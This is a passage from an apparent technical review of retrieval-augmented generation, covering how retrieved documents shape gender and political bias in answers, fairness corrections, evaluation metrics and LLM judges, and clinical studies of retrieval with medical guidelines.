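That is a plausible sensitivity. The same calculation for politics gives:

$$-0.50=s\times(-0.43)-0.85,\quad\text{so}\quad s\approx-0.8$$

A negative sensitivity would mean that more conservative documents make the answers more liberal. The formula does not allow for this, and the experiments with different embedders showed the opposite.

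The sensitivity can also be estimated by comparing two embedders. Kim and colleagues report the document skew at which each model's answers become balanced, and the slope of a line from the original embedder's result to that point is a rough estimate of the sensitivity.

| Model and topic | Sensitivity from adding retrieval, with no noise | Sensitivity from changing the embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gender | 0.40 | 0.98 |
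| Llama 3.1 70B, gender | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, politics | −0.81 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, politics | −0.79 | 1.00 |

Only the right-hand column contains sensible values. Even the plausible 0.40 for gender is less than half the sensitivity seen when only the embedder changes.

The reason is that $\epsilon$ is not random noise around zero. On the line for Llama 3.1 8B and politics, perfectly balanced documents would give answers with a skew of about −0.24. The closed-book skew is −0.85, so adding a document moves the answers about 0.6 towards the centre, whichever side the document takes. Kim and colleagues attribute $\epsilon$ to factors such as the document's quality and relevance.

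The formula therefore describes what happens when a developer replaces one embedder with another, but it cannot predict the effect of adding retrieval to a model that had none. Zhao and colleagues, who extended the formula to several documents, avoid this problem by estimating the starting level from answers with retrieval rather than from closed-book answers.

There is some evidence that retrieval can reduce bias. Adding retrieval lowered the liberal skew of all three Llama models and Mistral 7B by about 0.3 to 0.4. The two Gemma models, which started near the centre, became slightly more liberal. Gender skew changed by at most 0.1 in any of the six models.

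### Retrieving the opposite skew

Balanced documents can still produce biased answers. By the same rough linear fit, Llama 3.1 8B would still favour men by about 0.37 if half of its documents were about women. To balance its answers, more than half of the documents would have to be about women.

Kim and colleagues therefore trained the embedder to be *reverse-biased*. For questions such as one asking for a famous athlete, they rewarded it for placing documents about women closer to the question than documents about men. For political questions, they rewarded it for placing conservative documents closer than liberal ones. To preserve the embedder's general ability, they either retrained only its last few layers or blended the retrained version with the original.

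Llama 3.1 8B gave balanced answers when the documents had a gender skew of +0.38, which means 69% were about women if every document was about either a man or a woman. An embedder with 109 million parameters could offset the skew of a language model with 405 billion parameters in the same way.

Reverse-biasing the embedder lowered search quality slightly for gender and more for politics. Kim and colleagues scored the relevance of the top result from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over several search tasks. The original embedder scored 0.526. For Llama 3.1 8B, the embedder reverse-biased on gender scored 0.519, and the one reverse-biased on politics scored 0.481.

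Simpler methods did worse. Choosing at random among the top results hardly changed the skew, because most of the top eight documents were about men. Shifting each question's embedding towards the word "female" changed the skew but lowered search quality to 0.419.

The right amount of reverse bias depends on the language model. For politics, it ranged from −0.22 for Gemma 2 27B to +0.53 for Mistral 7B, and no embedder could balance Qwen 2 7B. A developer who changes the language model would have to measure the skew again and perhaps retrain the embedder. The experiments also put only one document in each prompt.

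Zhao and colleagues keep the embedder unchanged and choose among the documents it finds. Their method, FARO, picks the most relevant set whose predicted effect on the answers stays within a chosen limit, accounting for how strongly each position in the prompt affects the model. It reduced the skew in most of their tests, but it needs every document to be labeled with the group it concerns.

Both methods aim for a balanced average across all questions, which can conceal opposite skews on different subjects.

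### Gaps that cancel out in an average

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured gender gaps separately for each topic. Each question had several correct answers, and the model received two of them, a man and a woman, so the right reply was "both". The gap for a topic is the share of replies that named only the man minus the share that named only the woman, so a positive gap favours men.

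In Park and colleagues' main system, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered from five Wikipedia passages. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, before and after they corrected the system, for the five topics they use as examples.

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | −3.56 | +1.04 |
| Sociology | −0.92 | −0.19 |
| Literature | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Netherlands | +1.94 | −0.51 |
| Actors and filmmakers | +2.11 | +1.65 |
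| Average, keeping the signs | −0.04 | +0.42 |
| Average size, ignoring the signs | 1.75 | 0.70 |

Before the correction, the gaps that favoured women nearly cancelled those that favoured men, so the ordinary average was close to zero and the system looked neutral. The correction more than halved the average size of the gaps but moved the ordinary average away from zero. A developer who monitored only the ordinary average would conclude that the correction had made the system less fair.

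Park and colleagues chose these five topics because they illustrate the effect well. Across all nine topics in the study, the gaps before the correction averaged −0.64 with their signs and 1.69 without them, so positive and negative gaps cancelled only partly.

To correct the system, they trained a separate reranker for each topic. The training had three steps:

1. They measured which gender the system favoured on the topic.
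2. For each retrieved document, the language model answered the question five times using that document alone. Documents that led it to name the person of the disfavoured gender more often became the preferred ones.
3. The reranker learned to place preferred documents higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original scores.

This reduced the average size of the gaps from 1.69 to 0.83 points (51%) in tests with the same collection of questions but new pairs of people. On a separate collection, which Wu, Li and colleagues also used, the average size fell from 1.56 to 0.94 (40%). Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on both collections. The reduction was smaller, between 31% and 33%, when the researchers used a different reranker or replaced Llama 3 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3 70B.

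A single reranker trained on all the topics increased the average size of the gaps to 1.75, because it pushed most topics in the direction that the majority needed. Park and colleagues also tried a version of Kim and colleagues' retrained embedder. One embedder for all topics reduced the average size of the gaps only to 1.62, while a separate embedder for each topic reduced it to 1.18.

Most of these gaps are small. The system answered 55% of the questions in the first collection correctly, so errors unrelated to gender were far more common than the gender gap. The topics were also the easiest to correct, because Park and colleagues kept only those where the gap had the same direction in two samples. That rule excluded seven of the 16 topics with enough data, and on topics like those a separate reranker has no reliable direction in which to correct.

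### Fair documents and fair answers

Other researchers try to make the retrieved documents fair and check whether the answers become fair too. One approach is *fair-exposure ranking*, which gives each group a set share of the prominent positions in the results.

Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, compared an ordinary search with two corrected rankings, using GPT-4o mini and 4,800 Wikipedia biographies. The questions asked for role models and influential people in 48 fields. Although half the biographies were of women, the ordinary search gave women only 12.5% of the exposure, a measure that gives more weight to higher positions. One corrected ranking reserved about half the places for women. The other adjusted each choice as the list grew, so that women's share of exposure stayed close to half.

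| Ranking | Average distance from equal exposure | Women's share of cited sources | Correctly cited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 41.88% | 13.44% | 86.5% |
| Half the places for women | 25.17% | 35.08% | 87.5% |
| Adjusted at each position | 4.30% | 63.02% | 61.0% |

Adjusting each position nearly equalised exposure, but the share of people the model cited correctly fell by 25.5 percentage points. It also overcorrected, giving women 52% of the exposure and 63% of the citations, so the answers were more skewed than the documents. Reserving places was only a partial fix, which Tikoo attributes to women's biographies sitting low in the list. The study has a single author and 80 trials per ranking, so these figures are rough.

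Fair documents can also lead to unfair answers. In *Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems* (2025), Avula, Lee and colleagues asked Llama and Mistral models 368 open-ended questions, such as how a subject had changed over time. They measured each group's share of the retrieved passages and its share of the passages that supported the answer, and compared both with a target share. The answers were further from the target than the retrieved passages were, whether the prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 passages.

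Unfairness in retrieval affected the answers less as the number of passages grew. With 8 passages, each extra point of unfairness in retrieval went with 0.97 extra points in the answers. With 32, it went with 0.77. A longer prompt gives a model more passages to choose from, so its own preferences can have more effect. Larger models generally produced fairer answers from the same passages.

Park and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. On eight of the nine topics in their first collection, the search found the woman's article more often than the man's, but the system still favoured the man on four of the nine.

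*Debias RAG* uses retrieval itself to counter a model's stereotypes. Chu and colleagues keep a collection of stereotyped texts for the system to avoid. For each question, the system finds the closest of these texts, swaps the words for social groups to create reversed versions, and adds those versions to the ordinary search results. A reranker then favours passages that are relevant to the question and unlike the stereotyped texts.

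On the StereoSet gender questions, this brought Llama 3 8B's score to 53.85, compared with 57.70 closed-book and 58.93 with ordinary retrieval. Answers took 2.4 times as long to generate as they did closed-book, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary retrieval.

The test was not independent, however, because Chu and colleagues built part of the stereotyped collection from benchmark questions, including some from StereoSet, and used StereoSet questions to tune the reranker. Some of the improvement may also reflect reversed stereotypes rather than neutral answers. When asked to continue a story in which a mother comes into the house, Llama originally had her start cooking and cleaning. With the reversed texts in its prompt, it had her start drinking beer and playing pool.

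## How retrieval quality is measured

Balanced documents can still lead to skewed answers, so a score for the documents alone cannot show whether a RAG system works. Evaluations can score five properties:

- *Relevance:* whether a passage is about the question.
- *Support:* whether the passages back up what the answer states. Many tools call this faithfulness.
- *Correctness:* whether the answer is right.
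- *Usefulness:* whether a passage improves the answer that a particular model gives.
- *Currency:* whether the passage still holds on the date the question concerns.

Suppose the housing corpus contains three copies of the old 30-day page and one copy of the current 60-day page. The search returns the three old copies, and the assistant answers, "A landlord must give 30 days' notice." The most common scores are perfect even though this answer is wrong.

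| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Relevance (precision at 3) | 1.0 |
| Relevance (nDCG at 3) | 1.0 |
| Support | 1.0 |
| Correctness | 0 |
| Currency | 0 of 3 passages |

### Relevance

The two simplest scores count relevant passages among the top $k$ results:

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{\text{relevant passages in the top }k}{k}\qquad\text{recall at }k=\frac{\text{relevant passages in the top }k}{\text{relevant passages in the corpus}}$$

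If a search returns three old copies of a rule on landlords' notice periods but misses the current version, its precision at 3 is 1.0, because all three results are on topic. Its recall at 3 is 0.75, because it found three of the four relevant pages. Both scores would be the same if it had found the current rule and missed an old copy.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also takes account of how relevant each passage is and how high it ranks:

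$$\text{nDCG at }k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i^{*}/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the passage in position $i$, and $g_i^{*}$ is the grade that position would have if the passages were sorted from highest grade to lowest. For three passages graded 0, 2 and 4 in that order, the numerator is 3.26. The ideal order of 4, 2 and 0 gives a denominator of 5.26, so the nDCG is 0.62.

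The best-known public tests of RAG are part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a round with 105 broad requests, such as one about the effects of sport on society. Language models drafted a list of subtopics for each request, and people reviewed and edited the lists. NIST's assessors then graded passages from 0 to 4, giving a 2 to those that covered one subtopic and a 4 to those that covered four or more.

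On the 22 requests that the assessors had time to grade, the best system scored 0.69 on nDCG at 30, compared with 0.35 for plain keyword search. The assessors graded each passage by how many subtopics it covers, so an outdated passage that covers four still gets the top grade.

### Support and correctness

To measure support, TREC's assessors compare each sentence of an answer with the first passage it cites. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. *Weighted precision* averages these scores over the sentences that have a citation, and *weighted recall* averages them over all sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one uncited sentence has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5. The housing assistant's only sentence repeats the page it cites, so the answer scores 1.0 on both measures.

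An answer can score well on support and still be incomplete. In the 2025 results, the entry with the highest support score (0.84) fully stated only 6% of the facts that assessors considered vital, the lowest share among the 20 entries they checked by hand for those facts. The entry with the highest share of vital facts (39%) scored only 0.36 for support.

Measuring correctness requires a reference answer. For short answers, Ni and colleagues list exact match and F1, which combines precision and recall. A looser test checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer. It would mark "30 days, though some pages give 60 days" as correct if the reference were "60 days".

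For longer answers, many studies measure similarity to a reference text. ROUGE-L, which Dehghan and McDonald used, is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. If an answer says "A landlord must give 30 days' notice" and only the number is wrong, it still scores 0.86 because six of its seven words match the reference.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Sakib, Chisty and Zhang, 2026) tested answers from GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 48 health topics. The answers averaged 51.6% on similarity of meaning but only 6.2% on matching the reference's medical terms. The second score is too low because the test did not accept "myocardial infarction" as a match for "heart attack". The program that extracted the terms also found only 61% of the important ones in a check. Even so, a similarity score cannot show whether an answer contains the right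 drug or dose.

### Usefulness

A relevant passage does not help if the model already knows the answer or cannot make use of the text. Dehghan and McDonald therefore give the model one passage at a time and compare the result with its closed-book answer:

$$u(d)=\max\bigl(A(q,d)-A(q,\varnothing),\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $A(q,d)$ is the accuracy of the answer to question $q$ with passage $d$, and $A(q,\varnothing)$ is the accuracy without any passage. The maximum keeps the score from falling below zero.

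Raising negative usefulness scores to 0 hides the harm that passages do. If a model correctly answers "60 days" without retrieval but "30 days" after reading an outdated page, its accuracy falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The formula scores the outdated page 0, the same as a page on bicycle repair that leaves the answer unchanged. If three of ten passages correct a wrong answer, four make a right answer wrong and three change nothing, the average usefulness score is 0.3, even though the passages lowered accuracy by 0.1 on average.

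The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Dehghan and McDonald add up the usefulness of the passages from each group of Wikipedia articles. If one group's passages often spoiled answers and another's had no effect, both groups would have a total of zero.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the formula without the floor but record only whether the result is positive, so their labels also treat harmful and harmless passages alike.

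In tests of three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each model answered best with the passages that had been useful to it. Passages useful to another model worked less well, and passages chosen by people were often second best. This result partly follows from the definition of usefulness, because a passage counted as useful only if the model had already answered that question correctly with it. It still suggests that developers who change the language model should measure usefulness again.

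### Language models as judges

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model do the scoring. RAGAS, a tool introduced in *Ragas* (2023), uses prompts to score three properties:

- *Support:* the model splits the answer into separate statements and decides whether the retrieved text backs each one. The score is the share that it backs.
- *Relevance of the answer:* the model writes several questions that the answer would fit. The score is their average similarity to the real question.
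- *Relevance of the passages:* the model picks out the sentences needed to answer the question. The score is their share of the retrieved text.

None of these steps uses a reference answer, so none can show that 30 days is wrong. Newer versions can, by measuring context recall, the share of a reference answer that the retrieved passages support. The R package *ragR* (2026), for example, includes this score. The three old copies would score 0 if the reference were "60 days" but 1.0 if the reference were itself outdated.

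*ARES* (2023) describes a method that trains its own judge models. The developer supplies passages from the corpus, a few example questions and about 150 cases labelled by people. A language model uses the passages to write questions and answers, some of them deliberately bad, and the judges learn from these to tell good from bad. The judges then score a sample of answers from the system being tested.

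ARES uses the human labels to correct the judges' average and to give it a margin of error. For example, suppose the judges accept 80% of the answers overall. If they also accept 80% of the human-labelled cases, but people accept only 70% of those cases, the corrected estimate is 70%. This can correct for the judges' mistakes when people notice them, but not when people accept the same outdated text. If the corpus contains the old housing page, ARES could use it to write a training example in which "30 days" is the right answer.

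TREC's method of scoring long answers by their facts, which it calls nuggets, has a similar weakness. As *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes, GPT-4o lists facts from the passages judged at least "related" to the question and labels each one "vital" or "okay". It then marks which facts an answer contains. The main score is the share of vital facts the answer fully states. In the housing example, "the notice period is 30 days" could become a vital fact, and the wrong answer would get credit for including it.

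### Agreement with human assessors

Language models used as judges often disagree with people about individual answers but rank systems in a similar order. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both used three labels to rate how well a cited passage supported a sentence, and they chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Given how often each used each label, they would have agreed on about 34% by chance.

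GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with their 35%. On other topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%, but part of that rise may come from assessors accepting the suggestion.

The assessors made mistakes too. Another person re-examined 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. Among the pairs that assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the assessor on 31%. Assessors sometimes missed supporting text in the middle of a passage, while GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or treated police and security specialists as the same.

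Agreement on rankings was much higher. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 when they put every pair in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4o's ranking of the systems by support had a tau above 0.79 with the assessors' ranking, so the two rankings put about nine pairs in ten in the same order.

Pradeep and colleagues found the same pattern for nuggets. When GPT-4o did all the work, its rankings of systems had a tau of 0.73 to 0.90 with rankings that relied on human assessors. When it ranked answers to a single question, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54. In one comparison, the single-question figure rose from 0.49 to 0.66 when people edited the list of facts and GPT-4o only marked the answers.

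The 2025 round tested newer judges, with similar results. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B ranked systems by support much as the assessors did, but gave almost all of them higher scores. One system's weighted precision was 0.41 based on the assessors' judgments and 0.68 based on the model's. In a separate test of relevance grades on a five-point scale, the best automatic judge, also based on GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same grade as the assessors only 34% of the time. This is a strict test, because a 3 instead of a 4 counts as a disagreement.

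Automatic scores are a reasonable way to choose between two systems, but a weak basis for deciding whether a particular answer to a tenant is safe to send.

### A two-way test

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In one comparison in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two methods using Mistral 7B had the same accuracy, but each got seven questions right that the other got wrong.

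A two-way test counts the gains and losses from retrieval separately. It requires each model's closed-book answers, and it gives the model a valid document in one run and a bad one, such as an outdated page, in another:

$$\text{correction rate }r=\frac{\text{wrong closed-book but right with a valid document}}{\text{wrong closed-book}}$$

$$\text{spoiling rate }s=\frac{\text{right closed-book but not right with a bad document}}{\text{right closed-book}}$$

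The spoiling rate is Ahmed and colleagues' flip rate, extended to any kind of bad document. The spoiling rate and the correction rate are each misleading alone, because a model that always follows its documents has a perfect correction rate but the worst possible spoiling rate, and a model that ignores them scores 0 on both.

The test can distinguish between models that seem equally good at using evidence. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o and Claude Opus corrected their own errors about equally often, but GPT-4o abandoned correct answers about twice as often as Claude Opus.

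The two rates also show how many bad documents a system can tolerate. Let $c$ be the closed-book accuracy and $p$ the share of questions for which the search returns a bad document. Retrieval gains $(1-p)(1-c)r$ from corrections and loses $p\,c\,s$ from spoiled answers. The gains and losses are equal when:

$$p=\frac{(1-c)\,r}{(1-c)\,r+c\,s}$$

With a correction rate of 0.9 and a spoiling rate of 0.6, a model that is right 60% of the time closed-book has the same accuracy with retrieval when half of the questions get a bad document. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 14%. The same formula gives the 47% and 5% thresholds calculated earlier from Ahmed and colleagues' figures.

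The formula assumes that valid documents never make a right answer wrong and that bad documents never make a wrong answer right. Yigit-Sert's results cast doubt on the first assumption, because good passages also led GPT-4o to get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. A full test should therefore count both newly right and newly wrong answers for each kind of document. It should also repeat the closed-book run, because some answers change by chance.

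### What a test collection needs

To catch outdated text, a test collection needs more than relevance grades. None of TREC's 2025 labels records whether a passage is still current. Four additions would help:

- a validity period for each passage, with a link to whatever replaced it
- the date that each question concerns
- the correct answer for that date, along with any superseded answer
- the group that each question and each passage concerns, where there is one

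Dates are better than a "current" label, which would become outdated when the rule next changed. With dates, precision can count only passages that are on topic and were valid on the date in question. In the housing example, this would lower precision at 3 from 1.0 to 0. Recording the superseded answer lets a tester distinguish a model that repeated an old rule from one that made up a number.

Evaluators can use group labels to calculate accuracy gaps, correction rates and spoiling rates for each group. Some collections already include these labels. Dehghan and McDonald took their labels from TREC's 2022 Fair Ranking Track, which labels Wikipedia articles by features such as popularity and age. The age label can't replace a validity period.

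Each group also needs enough questions for a gap between groups to exceed the margin of error. If about 80% of answers are right, a 5-point gap requires about 500 questions per group. With 36 per group, roughly the number in Dehghan and McDonald's geography test, the gap would have to be about 18 points.

Labelling on this scale takes a lot of time. According to Pradeep and colleagues, NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to list the facts by hand, and about an hour to edit a list drafted by a model. Even at the faster rate, 500 questions for each of two groups would take about 1,000 hours. Short factual questions should need less time than TREC's broad ones, though.

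## Assessing retrieval in medicine

An ordinary accuracy score counts a trivial slip and a fatal drug dose equally, so evaluators of clinical systems grade errors by the harm they could do. They also check whether a source has medical authority and whether its advice applies to the patient. Many of these judgments require clinicians.

### Harm, authority and applicability

The World Health Organization divides harm to patients into five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Severe harm means symptoms that need life-saving or other major treatment and can shorten life or cause major lasting damage. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used these levels to rate the wrong next steps that researchers had added to case descriptions. When two clinicians disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating.

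Many of the worst errors in medical answers are omissions, which a support score does not detect. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four widely used clinical tools that rely on RAG on 1,100 tasks, based on cases in which primary-care doctors consult specialists. Acting directly on the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did better than the general models, but they are different products, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

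Similarity scores don't measure medical authority, so a national guideline and a doctor's reply on a consultation website can match a question equally well. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues, 2025) used doctors' online replies because they are easier to collect than guidelines. Its corpus held 58,897 Chinese online consultations about cancer. With retrieval from this corpus, ChatGPT-3.5's answers shared more words with real doctors' replies (the overlap score rose by 12.6%), and three medical experts rated the answers as more accurate. The overlap is weak evidence of better answers because the reference replies came from the same collection as the corpus, so a model could score better by imitating the doctors' style, whether or not their advice was sound.

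Even an authoritative source may not apply to the patient, since recommended drugs and diagnostic thresholds differ between countries. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested this with BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work with US and international editions. A language model compared the editions and wrote 731 patient cases on which their advice differs. It also graded each answer as acceptable or as a minor, moderate or major deviation from the right edition.

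Web search raised the Gemini models' adherence to the international advice by 4.2 percentage points, but they still did much worse than when the researchers gave them the right guideline directly. Google ran the study, and its models extracted the advice, wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, though physicians' ratings helped calibrate the grading.

### An expert evaluation of every stage

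Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 raters make 80,482 judgments about an ordinary medical RAG system. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 questions with and without retrieval, half from real patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams. With retrieval, each model received the top 16 passages from a corpus of research articles, clinical guidelines, medical textbooks and Wikipedia.

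Each question came with a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, and the lists held 1,924 facts in total. A passage counted as relevant only if it supported at least one of these facts, fully or in part. Nine medical students compared every passage with every fact for its question. Nine doctors in specialist training then checked the answers for false statements and missing facts, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used documents.

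Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. Coverage was better for patients' questions (53.6%) than for exam questions (27.8%), probably because an exam question often describes symptoms without naming the disease, so the passage that answers it may look different from the question. But when a patient's question asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

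The models also chose poorly from the passages they received. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama), and they left more than half of the relevant ones uncited. About a third of Llama's references did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers searched for a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of them.

The table shows how retrieval changed each model's results, in percentage points. The last row covers a larger set of 308 exam questions.

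| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Share of statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every required fact | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Share of required facts included | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | −0.6 | −3.6 |

Every figure fell, but most fell only slightly. GPT-4o's drop from 68.0% to 62.0% is a difference of 12 answers out of 200. Raters also agreed only moderately on which statements were true (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The results are good evidence that this system did not improve the answers, but weaker evidence that it made them worse.

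The facts missing from answers were often ones the search had failed to find. For these facts, Llama's completeness score fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, so the model dropped facts it would otherwise have included. For facts that the search found and Llama cited, the score rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. This rise overstates the benefit of retrieval, because a model that uses a fact is also more likely to cite the passage it came from.

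Kim, Sohn and colleagues then searched with the model's own closed-book answer instead of the question, so that the search would include the diagnosis the model suspected. They also trained a small model on the raters' judgments to discard irrelevant passages. The table shows how many points each model's accuracy changed from its closed-book score on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 published cases from the journal *JAMA*.

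| Model | Benchmarks, ordinary RAG | Benchmarks, improved RAG | *JAMA* cases, ordinary RAG | *JAMA* cases, improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved retrieval system beat the ordinary one for all nine models in the wider test. But the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with it than when they answered without documents. They probably already know most of what textbooks and published cases contain, so the documents add little and can still mislead them.

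When a system searches with the model's own answer, a wrong first guess misdirects the search. In one case about a child, the model first suspected a parvovirus infection, and the search then missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne disease.

Dermatologists reviewed the diagnoses that Llama 3.1 8B suggested for 40 real patients. The improved system included an appropriate diagnosis among its top three in 85.0% of cases, compared with 72.5% for the closed-book model. But the improved system, the ordinary system and the closed-book model each missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

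### Where guidelines helped

Retrieval has looked far more useful in studies that took both the questions and the corpus from the same guidelines. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) used two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. Two of the researchers wrote 85 questions about the guidelines. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which model had written it.

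GPT-4o mini's share of correct answers rose from 20.0% closed-book to 57.6% with five retrieved passages, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly with retrieval and 10.6% incorrectly. Only GPT-4o mini had a closed-book baseline, so the gain from retrieval is unknown for the other three models. One of the two raters had also helped write the questions.

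The four models gave 50 wrong answers with retrieval. One researcher traced 40 of them to the search. For example, it had confused surgery on the artery with inserting a stent, or returned tables that were unreadable after conversion to text.

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, tested retrieval on 300 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets clinical guidance in the UK. They split the guidelines into 10,195 chunks and had a language model write questions from them. On 7,901 of these questions, the best search method put the right chunk in the top ten 99.1% of the time. These questions are easier than real ones because the model wrote each one from the passage the search had to find.

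To assess the answers, the researchers used 70 questions with reference answers from the guidelines. The support score, judged by GPT-4.1 mini, rose from 34.8% closed-book to 99.5% with retrieval for o4-mini, and from 59.6% to 99.3% for GPT-4.1. Part of this gain comes from the measure itself, because a closed-book answer can get a low support score for relying on sound medical knowledge that the guideline does not contain.

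Seven clinicians in the UK's National Health Service also rated the answers. They gave GPT-4.1 an average accuracy score of 98.7% and o4-mini 96.6%. On average, each clinician judged one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of o4-mini's to be unsafe. They rated only the answers written with retrieval, so their scores don't measure how much the documents helped. Most of the unsafe answers left out key details, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The automatic scores did not reflect these omissions because none measured completeness.

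The two studies had different results for which search method works best. Both tested BM25 keyword search and the same OpenAI embedder, and measured how often the right chunk was in the top five results.

| Retriever | German neurovascular guidelines | NICE guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 74.7% | 92.4% |

Keyword search did about equally well on both corpora, while the embedder did much worse on the German one. The language may be the reason, but the chunks and questions also differed. A hospital would have to test retrievers on its own documents before choosing one.

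### Where guidelines did not help

An authoritative corpus can still lack the answer. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, with excerpts from US, European and WHO guidelines on HIV. The 63 questions ranged from basic facts to complex patient cases, and most came from US licensing exams. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 5 on understanding of the question, reasoning, medical knowledge, demographic bias and potential harm.

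Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores for understanding, reasoning and knowledge. The excerpts retrieved for a question about which cells HIV mainly infects did not contain the answer, because treatment guidelines rarely explain such basics. The models sometimes declined to answer and sometimes described the excerpts instead of answering.

The researchers then removed the questions for which a model had responded that the excerpts lacked the answer. Among the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama's scores on exam questions and complex cases but lowered them on basic questions. MedGemma improved only on the simpler exam questions. This second analysis favours retrieval because it leaves out many of the failed searches.

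GPT-4o's safety scores are also uncertain. Four clinicians rated nine of the answers, and GPT-4o ranked those answers in much the same order, but its safety scores averaged 1.22 points higher than theirs on the five-point scale. Clinicians therefore need to check the finding that retrieval left potential harm unchanged.

The difference between these results comes largely from whether the corpus covered the questions. The table compares the studies.

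| Study | Source of the questions | Corpus | Result with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Thio and colleagues | NICE guidelines | The same guidelines | Support much higher |
| Vach and colleagues | Two German guidelines | The same guidelines | Correct answers up from 20.0% to 57.6% |
| Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues | Basic facts and exam questions on HIV | HIV guidelines | Three of five scores slightly lower |
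| Kim, Sohn and colleagues | Patients and exam-style questions | Broad medical collection | Accuracy and completeness slightly lower |

When researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines, the corpus always contained the answer. These questions also ask for specific recommendations that a model may remember poorly, and GPT-4o mini scored only 20.0% on them closed-book. Exam questions test established knowledge that large models have often learned in training, so retrieval can improve fewer answers and worsen more of them.

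Broad coverage can make retrieval useful for exam questions too. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 questions of the kind cardiologists use to prepare for their board exam, with and without retrieval from a corpus of 123 cardiology guidelines and textbook documents. All 14 scored higher with retrieval, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. The models also rewrote the questions before searching, which probably helped.

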